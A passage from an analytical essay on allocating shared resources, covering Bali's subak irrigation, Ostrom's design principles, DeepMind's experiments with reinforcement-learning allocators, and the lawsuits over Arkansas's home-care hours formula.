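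The researchers compared these blocks with satellite images of six rice-growing regions of Bali. When water and pests mattered about equally, the model produced a similar mix of many small patches and a few very large ones. Lansing and colleagues concede that other processes can produce this pattern, so the match makes their explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. In the model, water shortages hurt every farm on a popular schedule equally, so no farm has the advantage of being upstream. The model can therefore explain why farmers would coordinate, but not why those with first claim on the water would give some up.

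### Advising the officials

Lansing had tried to explain the temples to the Asian Development Bank, which was paying for a large irrigation project, but the bank took little notice until he and Kremer had a model. The 1994 article describes a three-hour meeting that followed in an open pavilion, where Lansing sat between farmers from one subak and government agricultural officials. He had brought a prototype of the program for both groups to use. Two programmers from Apple were helping to adapt it, with funding from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, so that farmers could fit new rice varieties into the old schedules. The program would also compare fertiliser use between regions, with the aim of reducing it.

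The program only informed people, the lowest of the five degrees of delegation, and had no control over any canal. Officials and farmers could look at the same forecast, which presented the farmers' knowledge in a form officials were used to accepting. This partly answers Hayek's knowledge problem, because the officials learned why local schedules mattered without having to set them. But the article describes one of the program's first showings, which was too early to tell whether farmers' harvests improved as a result.

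Most likely, farmers returned to synchronised planting first, and the simulation helped persuade officials and the bank to stop opposing them. The US National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*, a summary of research it had funded, says that officials finally acknowledged their mistake after the simulation. But officials had slowly started to recognise the temples' importance by the mid-1980s, before Lansing and Kremer began working on the simulation in 1987, and Lansing and colleagues write that farmers returned to synchronised planting "spontaneously".

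### What the critics dispute

The longest dispute is over who ran the irrigation. The ethnologist Hauser-Schäublin (2012), in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, argues that local lords had a part in it and that Lansing selected historical sources to fit his theory. She is a party to the dispute, but historians have also described kings and nobles building dams and settling disagreements over water. Brooks and colleagues find the evidence for organisation by farmers more convincing, but think both groups could have been involved. They doubt that a king could have designed such a complicated system from scratch. If the lords did matter, Bali is weaker evidence that self-management can last for centuries. The evidence about the subaks of the 1990s would still be good, because researchers attended and recorded their meetings.

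Hauser-Schäublin also reports the anthropologist Andrew Vayda's criticism that the two main insect pests were much less of a threat before the Green Revolution. If so, controlling them can't have been the original purpose of the schedules. Lansing's side points to old manuscripts and colonial records that mention rice pests, including plagues of rats. Synchronised planting could therefore have been useful long ago, but this doesn't really answer Vayda's point about planthoppers.

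*Coordination in Irrigation Systems* (Janssen, 2007) re-examined the original Lansing–Kremer model and found that the subaks' ability to organise themselves was sensitive to how pests behave and how farmers make decisions. The 2017 simulations partly support this finding. Farms did well if they copied their best neighbour or the majority, but worse if they copied a neighbour at random, and harvests didn't improve if they copied the minority. But real farmers talk at length before choosing, so they probably do better than the crudest rules. Janssen has since published a version of the model that anyone can run, and another researcher has helped him fix bugs in it.

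Another anthropologist, Stefan Helmreich, argued that the simulation made the temples look like a natural, self-organising system and left out the colonial and state power that had shaped Balinese farming. The 1993 model includes rivers, crops, pests and subaks, but no landlords, taxes or ministries. That omission seems acceptable for comparing two schedules. It is more serious if people use the model to explain where the system came from, or to argue that communities will organise themselves if the government leaves them alone.

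### Ostrom's conditions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems for a long time. These are *common-pool resources*, which are hard to fence off and which each user depletes. Many economists had assumed that such resources would be ruined without private owners or a state in charge. In 1990 Ostrom published eight design principles that the lasting arrangements tended to share. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, restates them in order to apply them to shared data and computing power, but they fit the subaks more directly:

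| Ostrom's principle | In Bali |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Members farm land that shares a water source |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Schedules vary with rainfall and pests |
| Users can help change the rules | Farmers agree on schedules at meetings |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Neighbours can easily see one another's fields |
| Penalties that match the offence | Fines, loss of water or expulsion |
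| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Temple priests arbitrate |
| The state accepts the users' right to organise | The government withdrew this in the 1970s |
| Nested levels in larger systems | Subaks belong to regional temple groups |

The Green Revolution policy removed three of these conditions at once. Subaks lost the right to organise their own irrigation, farmers lost their say over the schedule, and one instruction replaced rules that had varied from valley to valley. But the subaks still existed, and farmers kept holding the temple ceremonies. This may be why they could resume the old planting cycles without building new institutions.

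Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee success. Lansing found one subak whose harvests were dwindling because its schedules were disorganised, and another that had collapsed under poor leadership. Bali also can't show which of the eight matters most, because the policy removed three of them at the same time. (Laboratory games with a shared pool can change one at a time.)

### Where self-management runs out

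The landscape made it easier for the subaks to coordinate. Their rivers refill from groundwater within a kilometre or two of each weir, so the farmers who affect one another's water can usually meet face to face. On a desert river, a farmer may lose water to people hundreds of kilometres away. Nested councils could connect them, but each extra level would make it harder for an ordinary farmer to influence decisions or check what others were taking.

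Unequal power is a harder problem. Upstream farmers share water partly because pests from their neighbours' fields can reach their own. In many allocations, the people with more power have no such reason to share. In the town that must choose between clinic sessions and housing repairs, people with sound roofs lose very little if other people's roofs leak. An AI adviser could show them how much damage the leaks would do, but it couldn't give them a reason to care. Poorer residents would need a guaranteed minimum, or votes that the others couldn't ignore.

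A subak also has no obvious way to represent outsiders. In the 1970s, people elsewhere in Indonesia needed rice, so they had a reasonable interest in how much Bali grew. The government reasonably asked how Bali could grow more, although its answer was wrong. It could have set a target for the harvest and let the farmers choose the planting dates, much as Castoriadis wanted factories to receive targets and organise their own work.

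Balinese rice farmers now compete for land and water with buyers who don't depend on a good harvest. According to Discover's *Raising Rice Right in Indonesia*, Bali has about 1,200 subaks, and many have shrunk as land and water were sold for hotels and other building. *The Balinese would like a word* (Lansing, 2012) put the loss at a thousand hectares of rice paddies a year and reported fears that a tipping point was close. UNESCO made the system a World Heritage site in June 2012. The listing recognises the subaks' value, but farmers still face this competition.

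The two-farmer game suggests how this could undo cooperation even among those who keep farming. Suppose pests are severe and a new hotel takes enough water to raise the downstream farmer's loss from 0.4 to 0.6. Planting together now leaves him with 0.4, while planting apart would give him 0.5, so he has reason to abandon the shared schedule. The upstream farmer could persuade him to stay by giving up some of his own water, but the two farmers would then be sharing the loss caused by the hotel.

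## Google DeepMind's experiments with an AI that shares out money

Researchers at Google DeepMind, an AI company based in London, have tried to get AI to find new rules for sharing money, whereas the computer model in Bali helped officials understand a rule that farmers had been using for centuries. In two sets of online experiments, they trained AI systems to divide money among groups of four people whose earnings depended on one another. The players were strangers earning a few pounds, without the shared history that holds a subak together. But the researchers could compare an AI with other rules by running the same game under each, which nobody could do with Chile's factories or Bali's rivers.

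### An AI trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had groups of four people play an investment game in blocks of ten rounds. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Everyone chose privately how many coins to put into a shared fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a "referee" divided it among the players.

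If the referee always divides the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin (1.6 divided by four), so the player loses money even though the group as a whole gains. In the experiment, payments into the fund declined over the ten rounds under this rule.

Besides equal shares, the researchers tested two other rules that people had devised. One, which they call libertarian, pays players 1.6 times whatever they put in. The other, liberal egalitarian, pays players according to the fraction of their own coins that they put in. Suppose the players start with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, the richest puts in half of hers, and the others put in everything. The fund of 17 coins grows to 27.2:

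| Rule | Paid to the richest player | Paid to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| By contribution | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| By contribution relative to means | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The last rule favours people who have little but give a large share of it, but it can discourage the player with the most to give. Even if all four players put in everything, each gets 8.8 coins back, so the richest loses 1.2. Under this rule, poorer players in the experiment learned to put in more, but the richest did not.

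Training an AI on live players would have taken too long and cost too much, so the researchers built simulated ones. They trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to imitate about 4,000 people who had played pilot games. The simulated players also voted, based on how much a referee paid them relative to their starting coins, because that had influenced people's votes most in the pilot games.

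The researchers then used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to raise a score. Here the score was the number of simulated votes the AI won against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other human rules in a simulated tournament. The AI trained on about five million simulated games.

Finally, new players played ten rounds under the AI and ten under a rival rule, in random order, then voted on which of the two should run the last four rounds. If three of the four players chose the AI, it had a 75% chance of running those rounds. The AI won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares, 60.8% against shares by contribution, and 54.5% against shares by contribution relative to means.

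That last lead depended on how unequal the players were. The study's preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), gives the AI's share of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule for each set of starting coins:

| Starting coins | Simulated players | Real players |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
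| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

The published paper combines the two most unequal conditions, in which the AI took 47.4%, and reports no reliable difference between the rules. Its test asked only whether the AI was ahead, so it couldn't have shown that the AI was behind. In the most unequal condition, 210 of the 372 votes went to the human rule. That isn't conclusive, because players in the same group tend to vote alike, but it gives no reason to prefer the AI there. The simulated players predicted a narrow win for the AI in every condition and so missed both its clearest victory and its defeat. (The preprint's breakdown adds up to 951 votes out of 1,768, or 53.8%, while both versions give the total as 951 out of 1,744. The difference is too small to change the conclusion.)

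### Why people voted for it

The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that it paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. *Deep mechanism design*, a later overview of this research, suggests why it won when everyone started with the same amount. Paying players in proportion to what they put in gives them every reason to put in everything, but nobody had told them the rule. The AI paid generous players more than their proportional share, presumably so that they would learn the rule faster. Part of its lead may therefore have come from teaching players a rule that someone could have explained in a sentence.

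The researchers also trained a second AI on simulated players who were rational rather than human-like. When players started with unequal amounts, this AI paid mostly the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. The richest player soon stopped putting coins in, and everyone ended up with less. Overall, 57.2% of people preferred the AI trained on imitations of human players.

The result is only partly encouraging for minorities. The richest player could protect herself by withholding coins that the others needed, much as Bali's downstream farmers could protect themselves by planting at a different time. A poor minority in a rich town would have nothing to withhold. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that maximising votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and suggest that designers could add protections to the objective. They also note that the disadvantaged players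 in their game always outnumbered the advantaged one, so the experiment couldn't really test this danger.

The players had a real vote, but only between two rules that the researchers had chosen, so "democratic" overstates their role. The preprint lists the choice of rival rules among the ways humans keep control, but the researchers made that choice. In a questionnaire, the best predictor of a player's vote was which referee they thought would make them better off. People in a town meeting might also vote selfishly, but they would at least hear from those who stood to lose.

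### The contest with human referees

The researchers also tested whether a person could do as well as the AI. They recruited 61 people who had already played the game and trained them as referees for up to an hour, including three full practice games with simulated players. Each referee earned £2 for every vote they received. Another 244 people then played one game under a human referee and one under the AI, with the four players in each group starting with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. The AI won 62.4% of the votes, according to the published paper (63.3% in the preprint).

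The researchers made the AI wait before each decision so that players wouldn't prefer it for its speed. The human referees seem to have lost because they reacted too little to what players put in. In particular, they rewarded poorer players too little for putting in most of what they had.

Three practice games are very few compared with five million. The researchers reply, reasonably, that the referees also brought a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair sharing, but that experience doesn't include guessing the votes of anonymous strangers. Each referee also worked alone, so the contest compared one allocator with another and didn't test what the four players would have decided together.

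The players didn't know which referee was the AI. This made the comparison of the two policies fairer, but it didn't test whether people would accept an AI as referee. The researchers concede that some might have preferred a human if they had known. They also say their results don't support "AI government". In their view, AI can help design a policy, but elected people should decide whether to carry it out.

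### A pool that players can exhaust

In the first game, a bad round didn't reduce the coins players received in the next one. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used a common-pool resource that players could destroy. The pool started with 200 units, shown to players as flowers in a field. Each round, a "manager" divided some or all of the pool among four players, who each decided how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever they returned grew by 40% and went back into the pool, which couldn't exceed 200 units or recover from zero. Players earned money from what they kept.

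They can keep the pool full forever if they return 1/1.4, or about 71%, of what they receive. With 50 units each, that means returning 35.7 and keeping 14.3. Anyone who keeps more does better as long as the others don't do the same. A sample screen in the preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), shows how quickly this can go wrong. The players receive 50 units each and return 14, 0, 0 and 28. Those 42 units grow to 58.8, so the pool has lost more than two-thirds of its flowers in one round. (The preprint writes the growth rate as 1.4 and the published paper as 0.4, but the game multiplies returns by 1.4 in both.)

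The researchers compared the AI with a family of simple rules, under which a player receives

*e* = *w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × *c*/*C*

Here *R* is the size of the pool, *c* is what this player returned in the previous round, and *C* is what all four returned. The weight *w* sets how much of the pool the manager divides equally. The rest goes to players in proportion to what they returned. In the round after the sample screen, three versions of the rule would divide the 58.8 units like this:

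| Rule | Player who returned 14 | Each player who returned nothing | Player who returned 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (*w* = 1) | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Mixed (*w* = 0.5) | 17.2 | 7.4 | 27.0 |
| Proportional (*w* = 0) | 19.6 | 0 | 39.2 |

Equal shares don't discourage players from keeping everything. The proportional rule does discourage this, but a player who returns nothing once gets nothing in the next round, so has nothing to return and is excluded for the rest of the game.

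The researchers trained the AI in much the same way as before, using 537 games to build the simulated players. But its score was now the total amount that all four players kept over 40 rounds, and votes had no part in it. They then assigned 40 new groups to each rule:

| Rule | Pool lasted 40 rounds | All four players still active | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% of games | 5% | about 0.1 |
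| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | none | just under 0.4 |
| AI | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

Players under the AI kept about 150% more in total than those under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. The Gini coefficients of the equal and mixed rules look good mainly because the pool usually collapsed and left everyone with little. (The paper says that all four players lasted in 55% "of these" surviving games. But no whole number out of 26 games comes to 55%, whereas 22 out of all 40 does, so the figure probably refers to all games.)

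### Brief exclusion and generous readmission

The AI also cut off players who returned too little, but typically for only one to five rounds. It then made them a generous offer, which gave them enough to take part properly again. Koster and colleagues compare this to strategies that punish a betrayal and then forgive it, which do well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard game about cooperation.

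The AI divided the units fairly equally when the pool was nearly full, and gave most of them to the players who returned the most when the pool was low. The researchers confirmed this with simulated players by giving the AI false figures for the size of the pool. The AI behaved much like the proportional rule when they understated the size by 90%, and shared more equally when they overstated it.

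This test also shows that a data error could make an allocator like this one start treating people harshly for no good reason. For example, someone might record a healthy fishery at a tenth of its true size.

### A rule in one line

In the vote-winning study, the researchers had deliberately given the AI no memory, so they could draw its whole policy as a simple chart. The common-pool AI remembered earlier rounds, and its policy was much harder to explain. The researchers therefore looked for a simple rule that would do roughly the same thing. They kept the formula for *e* and let the weight on equal shares depend on how full the pool was:

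*w* = (*R*/200)^*k*

They tried many values of *k* on simulated players, and 22 gave the highest total earnings. With an exponent that large, the weight falls very quickly as the pool shrinks:

| Pool | Weight on equal shares | Offer to a player who returned nothing | Offer to a player who made half of all returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 | 79.6 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 85.6 |
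| 100 | 0.0000002 | almost nothing | 50 |

The rule has no explicit provision for exclusion or forgiveness, but it produces both. Suppose the pool has fallen to 100, one player has just returned nothing, and the others return 80% of whatever they get. The pool then grows by 12% a round. Players can't return anything from an offer of less than one unit, so the player who returned nothing is effectively excluded until the pool reaches about 169, which takes five rounds. His first usable offer is then about 3 units, and if he returns 2 of them, the next is about 37.

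A lower exponent would let him back in earlier, when there was less in the pool to give him. The researchers found that this worked badly with simulated players, because those who came back to very small offers couldn't take part properly.

I think this is the most useful result in either study. The AI found a pattern of behaviour that the researchers hadn't built into their original rules, and the researchers turned it into a formula that anyone with a calculator can check. A player who gets 4.4 units can confirm that the manager applied the rule correctly and see what would have changed the result, which makes the decision much easier to contest. The AI sometimes excluded players right after they returned a sizeable amount, and nobody could have told them exactly why.

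### What the simple rule cost

In a second experiment, groups under the simple rule earned about as much as groups under the AI, and both earned more than groups under the proportional rule. The simple rule also produced less inequality than either. The researchers then trained a new AI on more games and compared it with the simple rule, using 80 groups for each. Groups under the new AI earned more, though Koster and colleagues describe the difference as slight, and inequality was again lower under the simple rule.

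Players clearly preferred the simple rule. They rated it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging people to contribute, and they were keener to play under it again. To get these benefits, the researchers had to accept a slightly lower total income.

This preference has at least three possible explanations, which the experiment can't separate. People may like rules they can understand, or they may have liked that the simple rule spread the money more evenly. The third possibility is that the researchers described the simple rule better, since they told players under it how the manager would respond to a full or an empty field, but told players under the AI only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Each group also rated only the manager it had played under, whereas voters in the earlier study had tried both.

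If the second reason is right, the players disagreed with the researchers about the objective. The retrained AI maximised total earnings and gave no weight to equality. In simulations, the larger the penalty the researchers added for inequality, the more both the Gini coefficient and total earnings fell. More training could not determine how large the penalty should be. An AI with a moderate penalty might have pleased players as much as the simple rule did, even if they understood it no better than the retrained AI.

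The players also had a rather loose understanding of the simple rule. According to the explanation, the manager would tend to give flowers to everyone when the field had a lot of them, and favour those who returned the most when it had few. A player who saw 180 flowers in a field that could hold 200 would probably expect a share, but would get only 4.4 flowers after returning nothing. The explanation left out the exponent of 22, which makes the rule work. A community would need to see a table of actual offers before adopting the rule.

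Making an allocation method easier to understand doesn't always make it perform much worse. A version of the first common-pool AI that had no memory did only slightly worse than the version with memory. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) describes simulations in which a simple rule adapted better than the AI that inspired it. Each individual in the model has a pool that they share with their neighbours, so the many pools overlap. Individuals who cooperate pay into their own pool and their neighbours' pools, and those who have become too poor can't cooperate.

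In this model, equal sharing reduced cooperation to almost nothing. Proportional sharing kept it at about 50%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. On networks in which a few individuals have far more connections than the rest, an AI planner raised cooperation to nearly 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

Oin and colleagues then derived a rule based on how many connections each pool's owner has. It protects poorly connected individuals from falling into poverty, rewards contributions among those in the middle, and redistributes from the best connected. The rule nearly matched the AI's results and held up better than the AI did when the researchers changed the network or the model's settings. But no people took part. The simulated individuals adjust their behaviour according to what is profitable in their neighbourhood, much like the simulated subaks in Lansing and Kremer's model,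 and they can't meet to discuss the rules.

### Whether people need a binding allocator

The AI kept its advantage as players gained experience. In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained AI and fell under the proportional rule, even though players under that rule had read exactly how much they could keep without shrinking the pool. This experiment didn't include the simple rule.

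Setting a default is a weaker kind of intervention, and it had a less lasting effect in a different common-pool game. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave players a default amount to take from the pool. A default that favoured the group reduced what people took, but only for a while. The effect of a default that favoured taking more also wore off, though more slowly.

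The two games are too different to compare directly, but together their results are some evidence that information alone won't protect a shared resource when people gain from overusing it. Players can ignore a default, much as they can ignore advice, while DeepMind's manager limits what each person can take. The limit doesn't have to come from a machine, since members of subaks agree on binding limits at a meeting.

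DeepMind's players couldn't meet, talk, organise, punish one another or change the rules, so they lacked the say in making rules that Ostrom considered essential for users. Koster and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people cooperate more when they can communicate, vote to exclude free riders or sign binding contracts, but say they wanted to know what a planner could achieve without these options. The planner seems to have achieved quite a lot. But a group that can organise might not need one, and these experiments didn't test which would do better.

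Players could protest against the manager only by returning nothing. The AI treated this the same as greed and cut them off. A real community would also include people who return nothing because they are ill or out of work. The researchers mention in their introduction that cutting unemployment benefits can make it harder for people to find work again, and both the AI and the simple rule at least let excluded people back in. But the simple rule leaves them with almost nothing while the pool is low, which is when they may need help most. Residents would probably want to add a minimum, which would somewhat reduce total earnings.

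The simulated players predicted the results of the common-pool game very well, even for the simple rule, which they had never encountered in training. A council could use something similar to try out a policy before imposing it on anyone. But the simulated players were trained on data from anonymous players in Britain and the United States who couldn't speak to one another, so a simulation built from them can't predict what happens when people call a meeting.

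A fairer test of self-management would give some groups a chat window and let them choose their own rule. Other groups could have the same freedom and also see the one-line formula as a suggestion, with a table of what it would pay. A third set would play under the AI, as before. The computing would be cheap, since the researchers ran each common-pool training experiment on a single graphics card in less than a day. Most of the money would go to participants, and the researchers paid nearly 5,000 people in the common-pool study alone.

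## Home care hours in Arkansas and the legal line between advice and decision

In January 2016 the US state of Arkansas began using a formula to decide how many hours a week a carer would help elderly and disabled people eat, wash and get out of bed. The formula was a fixed set of sorting rules, far simpler than DeepMind's AI, but it affected thousands of people who relied on this care, while DeepMind's players had only a few pounds at stake. Lawsuits forced officials to explain the formula under oath, so outsiders know more about it than about most government software.

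The hours came from ARChoices, a programme that pays for care at home so that people can stay out of nursing homes. It is part of Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for Americans on low incomes. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a handout for people in the programme, describes how the method for setting hours changed. Before 2013 a state nurse visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided on the hours. In 2013 the questionnaire grew to more than 280 questions, but the nurse still decided. From 2016 the nurse still asked the questions but had no say in the hours.

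### From answers to hours

The new method, called Resource Utilization Groups or RUGs, had three steps:

1. The nurse scored how much help the person needed with tasks such as eating or moving in bed, from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent), and recorded diagnoses and treatments.
2. Software used about 60 of these answers to sort the person into one of 23 groups.
3. The person received the weekly hours that the state had set for that group.

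Nurses had been able to grant up to 48 hours a week in the programme for older people and 56 in the programme for younger people. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that under the formula most people could get fewer than 40, with more for those who met special criteria, such as needing a breathing machine. People in the highest group could get 81 hours, but nobody had qualified for it by September 2016.

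Sorting people into groups creates sharp jumps in the hours they receive, like the jump that closed the town's clinic when the weight on repairs passed two. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the lawsuits, found that scoring a person 3 instead of 4 on certain items could cut their care by dozens of hours a month. Two nurses could easily disagree by one point about how much help somebody needs to eat.

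The state's main argument was consistency. Under the old method, two people with the same needs could get different hours because different nurses had visited them, and officials said this left room for favouritism. Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information* adds that federal regulators approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an "objective tool" to allocate hours. Recipients replied that nobody had produced evidence of favouritism. The worry could still be reasonable, since nobody seems to have measured how much the nurses differed.

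Whether the state was trying to save money is more disputed. In KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in-home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues*, De Liban said the state relied on algorithms to cut costs, but he was suing the state at the time. By the department's own estimates, quoted in the Legal Aid handout, cutting services could instead raise costs. A year of ARChoices cost $18,170 per person in total, including $8,504 for services specific to the program, compared with $50,100 in a nursing home or other institution. If cuts pushed one person into a nursing home, the extra $31,930 would cancel the savings from ending those services for nearly four others.

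The formula could rank people by need, but it couldn't determine how much care each group deserved. The department chose the hours and admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them. Without that data, nobody could check whether a group's hours were enough, even if the software had sorted everyone correctly.

### The size of the cuts

A review by the department in May 2016 found that 47% of the people in the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours. Some of those who later sued had lost a great deal:

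| Person | Condition | Hours a week before | Hours after | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethel Jacobs | Advanced dementia, feeding tube | 46 | 35 | 24% |
| Winnie Winston | Spinal disease, severe pain | 44 | 22 | 50% |
| Dana Wolf | Quadriplegia | 56 | 37 | 34% |
| Michael Yarra | Amputated leg, chronic infections | 42 | 33 | 21% |

Jacobs's figures come from Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016), and the others come from a 2017 opinion published by Arkansas Courts. Seven people brought the second lawsuit. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* (2017) reports that they lost 43% of their care on average, and that plaintiffs went without meals, risked falls and sat in their own waste.

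Some recipients gained hours, but the department gave no figures for the average gain or loss, so it is impossible to say whether the formula moved care from people who needed it less to people who needed it more. Legal Aid suspected that the formula did the opposite. Most of the roughly 100 people who had contacted Legal Aid in the past year had been receiving at least 40 hours and had lost between 20% and 60%. They weren't a random sample, because those with the largest cuts had the most reason to call a lawyer.

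### Nobody could explain the result

The best-known plaintiff, Bradley Ledgerwood, has cerebral palsy and has served as an alderman in the small town of Cash. His parents look after him, and the state had covered 56 hours of their care a week based on a nurse's assessment, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020). When families asked nurses about the cuts, De Liban recalls, the nurses blamed the computer. They were right, because a nurse who could see that someone needed 50 hours could not grant them.

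Craig Cloud, who ran the division in charge of the programme, and senior members of his staff testified that they didn't understand the algorithm, couldn't explain it and knew of nobody in the department who could. It was 16 pages long, and an outside company had turned it into software.

Recipients who appealed within ten days were supposed to keep their old hours until a hearing, but if they lost, they owed the state for the extra care. Recipients got an 18-page report of their answers, but it didn't help much if they couldn't tell which answers had moved them to a different group. At one point before the first court ruling, De Liban counted 196 appeals, of which nine had succeeded, mostly on procedural grounds. A success rate below 5% might suggest that the decisions were sound.

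At a federal trial in October 2016, the formula's designer, Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, worked out Jacobs's group himself and got a different result from the state's software. The company had installed a version of the formula that left out diabetes, and it had also miscoded cerebral palsy. The Markup (2020) reports that the two problems lowered the hours of hundreds of people. Fries later estimated that leaving out diabetes had harmed about 19% of recipients, though he called it a defensible choice between two versions of the formula. The company accepted that the cerebral palsy miscoding was its error.

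It took a lawsuit to find this out. Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the court's list of filings, records that the court awarded Legal Aid a total of $83,787, covering 378.9 hours of lawyers' work and $8,007 in costs. Jacobs had died by then, and the court made the award on behalf of her estate.

A formula has one advantage over nurses. Once someone finds a coding error, the state can correct every affected case at once, whereas nurses' mistakes have to be found one by one. But a nurse's mistake affects only her own patients, and another nurse may notice it at the next visit. In Arkansas, every nurse entered answers into the same faulty software, and none could correct its output.

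Fries, who designed the formula, had recommended phasing in the new hours and giving people some room to adjust the results, advice he said Arkansas ignored. He therefore wanted the formula to be more advisory than the state made it.

### What the courts decided

De Liban successfully sued Arkansas over its use of the algorithm, as Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports, but the rulings were narrower than that suggests. In the first case, the federal judge protected Jacobs's hours until trial but declined to block the assessment tool. His final judgment, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), favoured her on the claims that the state hadn't properly notified her of the change. The state won on the claim that the programme lacked ascertainable standards, meaning standards clear enough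 for people to find out how decisions would be made. The department then rewrote its notices, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*.

The seven plaintiffs sued in state court in January 2017, arguing that the department had adopted the formula improperly. The court stopped the department from cutting their hours, and the state's Supreme Court upheld that order later that year. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the ruling was that the cuts would cause irreparable harm, that the plaintiffs were likely to win, and that they didn't have to finish the department's appeals process first. The last point matters for *contestability*, because an appeals process that examines one person's answers is poorly suited to challenging the formula itself.

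In May 2018 the trial court barred the department from using the formula on anyone "unless or until" it properly adopted the rule. The public notice of the original rule hadn't explained that software would replace nurses' judgment.

According to Chief Justice Kemp's dissent in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the department brought the same formula to a legislative committee three days after the order, as an emergency rule, which needed no public comment. It claimed that people's health and federal funding were at risk. The official who had signed this claim later testified that she knew of no facts showing imminent danger, and that the programme's current recipients wouldn't lose federal funding. The trial judge called it a "manufactured emergency" and held the department in contempt. A majority of the Supreme Court reversed him, reasoning that the order had required only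 proper adoption and that an emergency rule was one lawful way to do that. Kemp dissented because he thought the department had deliberately evaded the order.

While the appeals were pending, the department adopted a permanent rule, and the trial court lifted its ban. The Supreme Court of Arkansas therefore dismissed the case against the ban as moot in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). De Liban's own account, *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, claims that a court threw the algorithm out. The ban stopped the state from using the algorithm for a time, but no court found it too inaccurate to use or held that a state must let a person set the hours. De Liban also writes that the legislature told the state to get rid of the system, which may have mattered more than any of the rulings.

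### The next system and its default

In January 2019 Arkansas replaced the formula with another assessment, called ARIA. A nurse from a private company asks the questions, an algorithm places the person in a tier that determines eligibility, and the department then writes a plan of services. Staff regained some of the work of setting hours, but the algorithm now mattered more for whether someone got any care at all. According to De Liban's *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the new system found 30% of participants ineligible.

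Three of them sued over what happened when they appealed. In *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas refused to dismiss the case, though it hadn't yet tested their allegations. They alleged that Jacqueline Dearmore's care fell from 143 hours a month to 103, although she had appealed in time and ticked a box asking to keep her services until the hearing. They also alleged that Ginger Elder went without any services for two months.

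The plaintiffs blamed a default in the department's computers. After the department sent notice of a cut, its system would make the cut within ten days unless staff stopped it. Stopping it required paperwork and manual entries in several offices and took at least three business days. For nearly two years, the division running the programme had allegedly assigned nobody to check whether appeals were on time. A valid appeal that arrived on the eighth day could therefore fail to prevent the cut. The plaintiffs counted about 30 people whose services the department wrongly cut or ended in this way.

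The state could have chosen the opposite default, under which no cut takes effect until a staff member confirms that the time for appeal has passed. Mistakes would then have cost the state some money instead of leaving a disabled person alone in bed. The department settled the case for $460,000 and promised changes (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case*, 2023).

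Other states have had similar disputes. Eppink (2023), a lawyer who challenged Idaho's budget formula for disabled people, told the US Senate that the formula sat in hidden cells of a spreadsheet and that the state had never validated the questionnaire behind it. The National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* describes a lawsuit that blames an assessment algorithm for cuts to home care. News From The States reports that officials told one mother, who keeps her daughter at home, that the daughter would have been in a higher funding tier if she had lived elsewhere. Somebody decided to count a family's unpaid care as a reason to pay for less, so the lower tier was not a software error.

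Arkansas is still reconsidering who should make these decisions. In January 2026, officials proposed having physicians, rather than a contractor, determine who qualifies for in-home personal care, according to KUAF's *Lawmakers question Medicaid in-home care eligibility proposal* (2026).

### When a score is already a decision

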